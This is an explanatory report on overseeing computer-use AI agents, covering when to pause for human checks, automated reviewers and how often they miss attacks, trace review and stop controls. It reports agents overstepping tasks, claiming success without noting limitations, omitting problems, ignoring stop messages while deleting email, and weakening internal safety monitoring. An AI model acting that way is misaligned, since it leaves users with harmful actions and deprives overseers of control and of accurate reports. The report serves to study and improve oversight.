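Zhou and colleagues varied the agent's accuracy in a 16-step image-editing task, with 10 seconds to confirm, 3 to diagnose and 10 to redo a step. At 70% accuracy or below, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. The number of checks fell quickly as accuracy rose above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained.

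Their experiment used accuracies of 87.5% to 93%, derived from their own early runs with agents. These figures were consistent with multi-step benchmarks of the time, on which agents finished only about 30% of tasks. Agents have since become much better. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 305 tasks with an average of 9.2 subgoals, each of which depended on earlier ones. Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of tasks and averaged 76 steps. If every step were equally reliable, its accuracy would be about 99.6% per step. The comparison is rough because steps differ in size between studies, but a reversible 16-step task now probably needs only a check at the end.

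For longer runs, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive a formula for the best number of steps between checks:

k* = ½ × (√(c² + 4c/β) − c), with β = −ln(1 − e)

Here *e* is the probability of an error in one step, and *c* is now the time for a check divided by the time for a step. After an error, the agent goes back to the last check and repeats everything since then, so nobody needs to find the exact step where the error occurred. When errors are rare and checks don't take too long, the best interval between checks is close to √(c/e) steps. Reducing the error rate to a quarter roughly doubles this interval.

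The table applies this formula to an agent that takes 5 seconds per step and a user who takes 10 seconds per check. The last column adds 20 seconds for the user to turn to the request.

| Errors per step | Best interval, user at the screen | Best interval, user busy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 steps | 5 steps |
| 1% | 13 steps | 22 steps |
| 0.4% | 21 steps | 36 steps |
| 0.1% | 44 steps | 74 steps |

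Longer intervals between checks don't necessarily mean fewer checks per run, because agents now attempt much longer tasks. With an error rate of 10%, a user at the screen would check a 30-step run about nine times. With an error rate of 0.4%, the user would check a 250-step run about 12 times, and that length is closer to the runs in *OSWorld 2.0*.

Zhao and colleagues tested their formula with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations, each using the previous result, and had a program check the results. The model got about 4.9% of steps wrong. At each of three prices for a check, the interval that the formula predicted would be cheapest was the cheapest of those tested. But a program can check a long chain of arithmetic as quickly as a short one, while people take longer to check more screenshots.

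If checking time is proportional to the number of steps checked, the best interval is a single step, because longer intervals save no checking time. The 38% drop in time per confirmation suggests that actual checking time is somewhere between proportional and fixed. The intervals in the table are therefore probably too long when the user has to review every step, and more realistic when a look at the current screen is enough.

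### When accuracy changes during a run

Both formulas depend on how reliable each step is. The simplest assumption is a constant error rate, and in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) Ord found that it explained well how success declines as tasks get longer. Ord later concluded that the error rate falls as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual curves of success against task length can't establish whether it does. The error rate may only appear to fall because the data mix easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant rate.

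Zhao also ran four experiments with two open models on a task that could be scored step by step. When the number of steps doubled, the models got fewer of the first steps right, even though those steps were the same. Much of this drop came from the longer lists in their instructions. Accuracy measured on short tasks may therefore overestimate accuracy on long runs, and a schedule based on it could have too few checks.

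Some parts of a task are also harder than others. Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step task in which steps 6 to 9 were only 75% reliable and all other steps were at least 90% reliable. The calculated schedule had more checks during those four steps, whereas a fixed interval would have spaced the checks evenly across the task.

An application could also learn the accuracy as it goes. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from benchmark results and updating the estimate after each success or failure:

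estimated accuracy = successes / (successes + failures)

If a starting estimate of 90% counts as nine successes and one failure, 30 more correct steps raise it to 39/40, or 97.5%, and the program schedules fewer checks. This works only if users check carefully. If they approve wrong steps out of habit, the program counts those steps as successes and schedules even fewer checks.

The program could instead pause when there are signs of trouble, such as an alarm from a monitor like CURA. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) tested a related idea with a larger model as the checker, and reports that checks triggered by events cost less per task than checks at the best fixed interval of three, five or seven steps. The fixed interval was also clearly less accurate on web tasks, but remained competitive on desktop tasks. Unlike a model, a person who gets an unexpected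 request may need time to return to the task.

Even a very accurate agent needs the check at the end. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the best agents scored 98% on 52 office tasks using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. But in 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no limitation. Repeating a task without a correction may not help, because for four of the models, between 29% and 54% of the lost points were on items that the model got wrong every time.

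### Steps that can't be undone

These calculations measure the harm from an error only by the time it takes to repair. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real errors can also cost money, reach the wrong person or permanently delete data. They leave these harms, and compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, to future work.

The two-step example can be extended to cover such costs. Suppose the first step selects the dates for a hotel and the second pays for a room that can't be refunded. Paying after a wrong first step causes a loss *L*, expressed as seconds of the user's time. A check between the steps prevents it. If *L* is large, the 5-second check is worthwhile when roughly

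(1 − p) × L > 5

The table shows the exact results for the example, including the time saved on repairs.

| Loss from paying after a wrong first step | A check before payment is worthwhile if accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| 10 minutes | 99.2% |
| 1 hour | 99.86% |
| 8 hours | 99.98% |

When an agent takes several unchecked steps before the payment, the relevant accuracy is the probability that all of them are right. For ten steps that are each 99.9% accurate, that probability is 99.0%, so a possible loss of one hour easily justifies a check. More accurate agents therefore need fewer pauses for reversible work, but they still need one before almost any serious, irreversible action.

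One prompt just before the payment can show both the result of the earlier steps and the proposed click, so checking both takes one pause.

The loss should also include whatever the action makes impossible later. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action can limit every correction that follows. A non-refundable flight on the wrong day, for instance, may force the user to change the hotel as well.

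Redoing work can cause new harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents restored to an earlier state sometimes repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments, and that half or more of simple retries in tests produced duplicate effects. In the two-step example, a redo takes 20 seconds. If it also charges the card again, the harm is much greater than the lost time, so the program should treat repeating a payment as another irreversible step.

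Forced checks needn't be frequent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, a run of 250 actions would contain two on average. However, Claude classified the actions, and almost half of them were in software engineering. An agent that sends messages and makes purchases may need more checks. The program also has to recognise which clicks are irreversible before it can force a check on them.

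### When the user misses the error

A check prevents a loss only if the user notices the error. Anthropic's professional testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If users catch errors at that rate, the 5-second check before a possible one-hour loss is still worthwhile when the chance of an earlier error is above about 1%, but it prevents less than a seventh of the expected loss.

If the possible loss is large enough, it is therefore better not to let the agent act at all. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) derives this result for agents that act on remembered facts and can check them first. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the booking is wrong, and a check gives the right answer 90% of the time. After a favourable result, the chance of an error is still 1.2%. If making the payment personally would take the user one extra minute, the agent shouldn't pay when the possible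 loss is above about 82 minutes, whatever the check finds, so a takeover is safer than an approval prompt.

If a user misses an error at an intermediate check, everything before that check counts as right, so a user who later notices something wrong starts searching from a point after the error. In five of the 40 trials with real agents, participants failed to identify an error. In the three of these that involved Overcooked, they noticed that the result was wrong but couldn't find the original mistake, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself.

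Finding approximately where a run went wrong may not be enough to repair it. In one example from *ReplayRCA* (2026), several AI models diagnosed a failed 44-step customer-service run. Diagnoses only one step apart led to very different success rates when the agent continued from the diagnosed step. The calculation would therefore need to include how much is lost when a repair fails.

Asking a person who is often wrong can also be worse than letting the agent decide. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) calculates when a robot that has to repair a failure should ask for help. In its example, the person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. Under the example's penalties, a robot whose own diagnosis is right 40% of the time should ask, but one that is right 80% of the time should act. As the penalty for asking rises, the accuracy below which the robot should ask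 falls.

Approval fatigue changes these probabilities over time. Zhou and colleagues' sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and they assume in their calculation that the user checks the fiftieth step as carefully as the first. If each check makes the user a little less attentive at the next, unnecessary early checks also make a later check before a payment less reliable. A schedule that accounts for this would leave out checks that save only a few seconds.

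### Tasks without a clear right answer

For many everyday tasks, nobody can say in advance whether a step is right. In two of the hotel bookings that Zhou and colleagues observed, the agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport connections, and participants struggled to decide whether this was an error. An accuracy of 90% has no clear meaning for such a choice, so the formula can't determine when to check it.

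Users also judge a task's importance and difficulty for themselves. One participant wanted more checks for trip planning than for groceries. But the agents often failed at the shopping task that many participants considered trivial, so the calculated schedule included more checks than they expected.

When the right choice depends on the user's preference, the agent should ask about it before doing any work that relies on the answer. For the Lisbon booking, it could ask whether a better location is worth another €10 a night. A later check can then compare the hotel on the screen with the user's answer.

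## Letting another model do the reviewing

Calculated pauses still need a person at the computer and paying attention. OpenAI and Anthropic now let users of their coding agents hand most approvals to an *automated reviewer*, a second model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person. Most evidence on such reviewers comes from coding agents, which act mainly through written commands. Results are more mixed for agents that work through the screen.

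### Which actions go to the reviewer

OpenAI released its version, Auto-review, for the coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in agreed folders and run local commands. Nobody reviews these routine actions. When Codex needs something from outside the sandbox, such as a missing software library, the process is as follows:

1. Codex asks for permission to run the exact command.
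2. A separate Codex agent, the reviewer, receives the request in place of the user.
3. The reviewer considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effect, and returns a decision with a reason.
4. If the reviewer approves, the command runs. If it refuses, Codex looks for a safer way or asks the user.

The same happens when Codex tries to edit files in other folders or open a new website with its browser tool. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that the reviewer is a separate agent because OpenAI optimises the working agent to finish the task, so it may treat a boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a single action should run.

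Claude Code's auto mode allows read-only tools and edits inside the project folder without sending them to a classifier, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The user can review and reverse those edits later. The classifier checks nearly everything else, including most commands and web requests. Users' narrow standing rules still apply, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow any program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

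The classifier treats anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. For example, a user who says "cancel my job" hasn't approved cancelling whichever job on a shared system has the most similar name. The classifier is also designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or type the command themselves.

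### What the reviewer knows

The two companies give their reviewers different information.

| | OpenAI's Auto-review | Anthropic's auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Proposed action | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's visible messages | Yes | No |
| Results of earlier actions | Yes | No |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |

Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the classifier because they could lead it to a bad decision, for instance through a claim that the user had implicitly agreed. It also withholds the results of earlier actions because they include web pages and files, which may contain prompt injections. A separate filter scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to any that look suspicious.

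Without the results, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the agent may have looked it up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation because, in its tests, adding the agent's messages and the results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

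Anthropic has since given the classifier selected facts from the surrounding software, such as whether a code repository is public. OpenAI's reviewer can look up such facts with read-only checks, though OpenAI notes that the reviewer rarely does.

### How many interruptions remain

Trębacz and colleagues show the effect of Auto-review in a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. OpenAI's claim that Codex stops for approval roughly 200 times less often comes from this comparison.

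The ratio depends on the sandbox, because a tighter one sends more requests to the reviewer. It also measures only convenience, since a reviewer that approved everything would never interrupt the user.

OpenAI tested safety separately, on artificial cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped its task, for example by weakening security settings. It denied 99.3% of prompt-injection cases that involved running hostile code or sending data out. The prompt-injection rate falls to 90.2% when deletions and tampering are included, although the researchers often agreed that the cases it allowed weren't serious enough to block.

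In real use, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved, so it rarely blocks what users would allow. But this agreement is weak evidence of good judgment if users approve most requests without much thought.

### What Anthropic's classifier caught

In the experiment with 1,053 professional testers, Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the planted dangerous commands, or 89%, while the testers refused 13.6%. The classifier's success rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer. Anthropic also reports how often the classifier and the testers disagreed, so readers can calculate how often both stopped a command and how often neither did.

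| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Having the same testers check the commands the classifier let through would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

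Real mistakes are often less obvious than these clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic also collected 52 cases from its employees' real sessions in which an agent had gone too far. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history.

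*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests this kind of judgment, in which context determines whether an operation is allowed. It compares four ways of setting up the review on 40 groups of related cases. The best setup handled every case correctly in 34 of the groups and the worst in none, so the design of the review can matter a great deal.

Outside testing has improved Anthropic's classifier. In a two-week trial with the research company Apollo Research, its miss rate on deliberately difficult attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the revised version caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

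Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, as graded by a model, occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches to manual review when working on live systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because the work is riskier.

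When the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. If the agent is running without a user interface, nobody can answer, so the run ends. Auto-review interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic didn't say in the announcement whether the change covers control of desktop applications, and the supporting data come only from Claude Code.

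### Why clicks are harder to review

According to OpenAI's documentation in May 2026, Auto-review could answer requests to leave the sandbox, but for computer use the user still had to approve each desktop application. OpenAI's guide to computer use described the same arrangement in June. OpenAI has since merged Codex into the ChatGPT app, where TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* lists Auto-review as one of three permission levels. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of OpenAI's notices, shows no change to application approvals between late October and 18 November, so users probably still have to approve each application themselves.

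One reason for caution is that a sandbox boundary doesn't separate safe clicks from dangerous ones. It separates edits inside the project folder from edits outside it, but it doesn't separate a hotel search from a payment on the same site. So an automated reviewer has to examine every click, or another system has to select the ones that matter.

Anthropic's way of protecting its classifier is also hard to copy. A click means little without the screenshot, so a reviewer of clicks needs the material that Anthropic withholds from its classifier, including any hostile text on the page. If the reviewer relied on the agent's description instead, it would receive the agent's misreadings too. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) notes that earlier defences typically depend on the model's own representation of the task, the action or the screen.

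It is also hard to decide when a reviewer should step in, because one operation can take many clicks. To send an email, for example, an agent opens a message, selects the recipient, writes the text and presses "Send". *MobileGrail* (2026), which develops reviewers for phone agents, lets the reviewer block the agent as soon as the agent has begun a specific unauthorised operation, the operation's object is identifiable, and the reviewer can offer a concrete correction. If the agent is emailing the wrong person, the reviewer could block it when it selects the recipient, but not when it opens the message, because it might still choose the right person.

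### Tests on screen actions

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tests reviewers on individual clicks and keystrokes, using 2,264 actions by computer-use agents that people had labelled. An action counted as misaligned if it followed an attacker's instruction, caused unauthorised harm or had nothing to do with the task. Clumsy but genuine attempts to complete the task did not count as misaligned.

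The reviewer DeAction first checks each action quickly and approves those that are clearly right. For the rest, it looks for injected instructions, interprets the click, predicts its effect and compares that effect with the user's request. It doesn't use the agent's reasoning. It also replaces old screenshots with short summaries, which made its decisions faster and more accurate.

With its best model, DeAction caught 76.8% of the misaligned actions, and 89.9% of its alerts were correct. But 44% of the actions in this test were misaligned, presumably far more than in ordinary use. The results imply that DeAction wrongly flagged about 7% of the aligned actions. At that rate, it would raise about two false alerts during a 30-step booking with no misaligned actions. If only 1% of actions were misaligned, about 90% of its alerts would be false.

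Everyday actions are probably easier to judge than those in the labelled set. In live runs, DeAction flagged only 16% of all steps, even though it used a cheaper model that had wrongly flagged about a quarter of the good actions in that set. The table shows how DeAction affected three agents, first on tasks with prompt injections and then on ordinary OSWorld tasks.

| Agent | Successful attacks, without → with DeAction | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with DeAction |
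|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% → 6% | 42.9% → 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use model | 42% → 4% | 26.0% → 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% → 2% | 39.0% → 39.6% |

DeAction prevented most of the attacks without much effect on ordinary work. Injected instructions were the easiest problem for it to detect, because they leave text on the screen. It was worse at detecting the agent's own mistakes, partly because it sometimes misinterpreted what a click at given coordinates would do.

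In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) focus on such mistakes. They took tasks that an agent could already complete and added something the agent should leave alone. In one task, the user wants to clear YouTube from the browser's history, which also contains other sites. An agent that deletes the whole history completes the request but also destroys records the user wanted to keep.

Four models first reviewed 324 single actions, classing each as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was right 79.9% of the time. Some of its errors would have been harmless in practice, because they confused unrelated actions with unsafe ones and it blocks both. But on the 58 actions from tasks with added hazards, no model was right more than 57% of the time, and answering "allowed" every time would have scored 53%.

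Gemini then reviewed Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 45 complete tasks. Without a reviewer, the agent had finished 28 safely and 17 unsafely. Gemini made one of the unsafe runs safe and halted another, but it also halted a run that had previously succeeded, so the number of tasks completed safely stayed at 28. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan conclude that hazards that mislead an agent are also hard for a reviewer to recognise. The two models came from different companies, so using another company's model as the reviewer doesn't solve the problem.

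All these models are older than current ones, and Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models made better reviewers. A July 2026 test of newer models included browser tasks done through screenshots, but it covered only prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the test from Trajectory Labs, which ran each of 72 attack scenarios ten times.

No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With approvals bypassed and no automated reviewer, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so nearly all of this result comes from the models' own resistance. Auto-review was associated with a larger drop for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from 19.03% of attacks succeeding to 5.83%. The test did not include the protections built into both companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

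### Delay, computing cost and wrongly blocked work

In live tests by Ning and colleagues, the average step lasted 28.1 seconds, of which review took 7.2. The quick check approved 45% of actions in an average of 3.2 seconds. Review is still faster than most of the human decisions that Hossain and colleagues timed, but it would slow a fast agent considerably. GPT-6 Astra takes 4.7 seconds per action, so adding 7.2 seconds to each would make a run take about two and a half times as long.

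Smaller models can do some of the reviewing. DeAction's costs fell by 65% when cheaper models handled the quick check and the summaries, with little loss of accuracy. Using a weaker model for the detailed analysis made the results noticeably worse.

Anthropic also saves computation by reviewing in two stages. A quick first pass outputs only yes or no and tends to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the classifier reviews the same information again with written reasoning. In 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for both stages together. But the second stage also let through more dangerous actions, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on the 52 real cases of agents going too far.

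At a rate of 0.4%, a run of 250 harmless actions would contain one wrong block on average. A wrong block usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and tries another way. In Gusto's data, about 10% of sessions included a denial, though some of those denials will have been correct. Anthropic says the classifier adds a small number of tokens per action and that it no longer charges for them on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

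### How much of the job to hand over

The strongest argument for an automated reviewer is that it checks the fiftieth request as carefully as the first. It can also make people less likely to switch off review. According to Vorwerck, Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic recommends auto mode over skipping approvals, but says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

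Critics can reply that even a small miss rate matters when agents do much more work unattended. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier let through 116. At that rate, an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before the classifier let through as many as the testers did. Longer runs and parallel agents could account for part of that increase. One engineer at the robotics company Nuro usually runs three or four sessions at once and only checks in when necessary.

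Other protections can catch some of what the reviewer misses. OpenAI (2026) also limits which websites Codex can reach from the company's computers, blocks certain commands outright and keeps logs for its security team. These measures matter because Auto-review examines only requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review is not meant to protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

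A series of harmless-looking actions can also add up to something the user never wanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows the whole run. It can pause the run and alert the user, who may continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. It judged the remaining misses minor. Such monitors need protection from the agents they watch. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring during routine work (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

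Adding more reviewers does less to fix errors that the models share. Withholding the agent's explanations from the reviewer keeps the agent from passing on a bad argument, but the results from *OSGuard* show that a reviewer can make the same mistake on its own. Supplying facts that neither model has to infer probably helps more. For instance, before Claude Code discards changes to a project, the classifier receives a list of unsaved work from the version-control software.

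A user who gets three questions in 10,000 actions may take each one more seriously, but will know little about the run that led to it. Claude Code has the same weakness when it returns to manual approvals after repeated blocks, because the run may already be in trouble and the user may be busy elsewhere. Bainbridge described this problem in control rooms.

Users can avoid some of this by deciding in advance which actions they want to approve themselves. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. The Nuro engineer returns to manual approval when Claude comments on colleagues' code, and reads each comment before it goes out. Codex supports rules that require a person to approve chosen commands every time. Someone booking a hotel could let the automated reviewer approve the searching and form-filling but approve the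 payment themselves.

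## Checking, stopping and undoing after the agent has acted

Some mistakes get past both human and model reviewers. The user then has to find them in the agent's work, stop the agent if it is still running, and undo what it did. If the Lisbon hotel allows free cancellation until 10 March, a user who doesn't notice a wrong date until 11 March may have to pay.

### How people review a trace

Someone who returns to a finished task usually sees a short final answer and can then look at the trace, the record of what the agent did. In Magentic-UI, the trace contains the plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, which Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues published in February 2026, reports three studies of how well people find errors in such traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of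 one large technology company.

The first study uses the sessions where people ordered a pizza, collected recipes and compared aquarium prices. Eight participants looked mainly at the final result, or checked further only if something in it seemed wrong. Nine found the text, plans or screenshots too long or repetitive.

The errors participants missed were small but changed the result. Ten of 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the pizza task, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

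Checking the cart would have exposed that error faster than reading the logs. So it makes sense to first compare what the application shows with the request, and then open the trace only at the step that looks doubtful.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers with one of three summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a short text linked the agent's claims to screenshots, and a checklist showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The checklist took longest, at almost nine minutes per task. Each summary was tested on a different set of only three tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap.

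Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely, because a search can follow sensible steps and still pick up the wrong number in one of them.

### A faster review that found no more errors

For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

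| | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time when people correctly found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Share of all judgments that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. People who found an error were on average 41 seconds faster with the new display, and times typically varied by about 62 seconds, which gives a g of −0.65 after the correction. If the times follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen search with the new display would be faster than a randomly chosen search with the old one about 68% of the time.

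This figure covers only the errors that people found. Across all answers, the average time fell only from 233 to 221 seconds, and the effect was −0.29.

An accuracy effect of 0.18 is very small, amounting to 37 correct judgments out of 48 compared with 35. The published averages imply that people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two additional correct judgments came from people rejecting fewer right answers.

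The third row is the most worrying because people who missed an error rated their confidence more than a point higher with the new display. A user who feels certain about a wrong booking has no reason to check it again before the cancellation deadline.

All of these estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants and 11 missed errors per display. The interval for time includes a slight slowdown, and the interval for confidence barely excludes no effect. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have made the results for the two displays more similar. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect people to make less effort in everyday use.

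The display may have caused some of the false confidence. The researchers prepared it by hand and followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the user saw a green tick.

### Tying the report to recorded evidence

A report can avoid this problem by drawing on what the software recorded instead of what the agent claims. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, developed a method for this with coding agents. For the record of a run, it works as follows:

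1. A program divides the record into units. Each is a paragraph from the agent or a tool call together with its result, and each keeps its place in the original.
2. The program groups units that belong together: what the user asked for, what the agent did, and what it reported.
3. It arranges these groups by task and links tasks that refer to each other.
4. A language model reads the arranged record, names a decision that the user should verify, and cites the units that support its finding.

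The first three steps use no language model, so they can't add an event that never happened. In the fourth step, the model's assessment of the evidence may still be wrong, but the user can open the cited passage and check.

One test used 100 real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to something. The reviewing models received only the record up to the objection. When the record was organised, the share of sessions in which a model cited at least one correct piece of evidence rose modestly, from an average of 51% to 56%, with gains for all eight models tested. Organising the record helped more when models had to locate planted changes in software that still passed its existing tests. Their average score for finding the right lines rose from 0.41 to 0.56 out of 1.

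A useful reviewer must also avoid raising issues when nothing needs attention. Sun and colleagues tested three models on this, using 50 sessions with a decision worth raising and 50 without one.

| Model | Sessions correctly flagged, unorganised → organised record | Sessions wrongly flagged, unorganised → organised record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% → 94% | 88% → 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% → 58% | 40% → 30% |
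| GLM-5.3 | 46% → 54% | 36% → 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly everything, so a user would learn very little from its alerts. GLM-5.3 gave far fewer false alarms but missed almost half of the decisions. Across the three parts of the benchmark, the method improved detection in all nine comparisons and reduced false alarms in eight.

Sun and colleagues also built the method into Codex and tried it on five research tasks, once with it and once without. In all five, Codex disclosed a problem with the method in place that it had left out without it. In one task, for example, its test of an online service had passed only because it reused a stored response, and with the method Codex disclosed that it hadn't verified the live connection. But all the reviewers in these experiments were models. Nobody has tested whether people with such reports catch more errors, and the green ticks in the Magentic-UI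 study are a reason not to assume they do.

The best evidence of what a computer-use agent has done is often a new look at the application. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a prototype that shows the user three columns: what should change, what must stay the same, and what the screen currently shows. If a user postpones a briefing by a day, the calendar entry and the team announcement should change, but a flight booking should not. When the agent reports that it has finished, a separate model call checks both conditions against fresh screenshots before the task counts as done.

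TaskVM met every condition in 21 of 36 test tasks, compared with 18 when the same underlying model, GPT-5.6 Sol, worked directly. The gain is small for a test of 36 tasks. One model also filled every role, so the checker may share the agent's misreadings. In a separate study, 37 people saw replayed runs through TaskVM and through a chat interface. They reported more control over recovery and more trust with TaskVM, but the outcomes were identical, so the higher trust does not show that they would have caught more mistakes.

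For the Lisbon booking, an evidence-based report might link "12 to 14 March" and "free cancellation until 10 March" to the confirmation page, and mark "quiet street" as unverified.

### What a stop control has to stop

Summer Yue's messages telling OpenClaw to stop went to the agent, which carried on deleting email. A dependable stop control acts on the program that executes the agent's actions, so it works whether or not the agent cooperates. It has to deal with several things that may still be under way:

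- *The reply in preparation.* The model may be choosing its next action when the user presses stop. The program must discard that action when it arrives.
- *Queued actions.* If the model has requested a batch of clicks, the program must drop the ones it hasn't carried out yet.
- *Parallel runs.* An orchestrator may have given work to other agents, and each needs the same order.
- *Remote sessions.* An agent in a cloud browser continues after the user closes the laptop. The stop command has to reach the remote machine, and ideally also signs the agent out of the accounts it was using.
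- *Programs the agent has started.* A script that deletes files doesn't need the agent any more once it is running.

TaskVM handles late replies by numbering each period of a run. The number goes up when the user pauses the agent and changes the task, and TaskVM discards any action that then arrives with the old number. The pause takes effect at the end of the current step, and Yang and colleagues don't claim that it reverses anything already sent to the application. In their tests, TaskVM passed all 36 checks of whether pausing and stopping worked.

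How quickly a stop must take effect depends on what the agent is doing. Some agents, such as GPT-6 Astra, run actions in batches. A user who sees a wrong click usually has several seconds to stop the next batch, but cannot stop the rest of a batch that has already run. A typed command does not allow the user that time, because it can empty a folder before the user has read it.

The stop button's delay may matter less than the time the user takes to notice the problem and reach the control. A stop control on the user's phone would have helped Yue more than a button on the computer that stopped the agent a second sooner. The agent must also be unable to operate the control. An agent that can approve its own actions, as Magentic-UI's did with the protections off, could presumably press "resume" as well.

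Stopping an agent immediately can leave things worse than if it had never started or had finished the task. If a user who is switching hotels presses stop after the agent has cancelled the first room but before it has booked the second, the user is left without a room. An agent stopped while dragging a file may also leave the mouse button held down, so that the user's next movement drops the file somewhere unexpected.

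Two stop controls would help. One would stop everything at once, for example when the agent is deleting email. The other would let the agent finish or reverse its current operation before stopping, for example when it has only chosen a poor hotel. After either kind of stop, the program should use the record of actions, not the agent's summary, to list what the agent completed, what it left half done and what is still running. Otherwise the user may repeat a payment that has already gone through.

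### Four ways to undo

"Rollback" can mean resetting the agent's memory or undoing its changes to the world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a program can always delete part of what an agent remembers, but can only partly reverse what the agent has changed. Resetting only the memory can therefore lead the agent to make the same payment twice.

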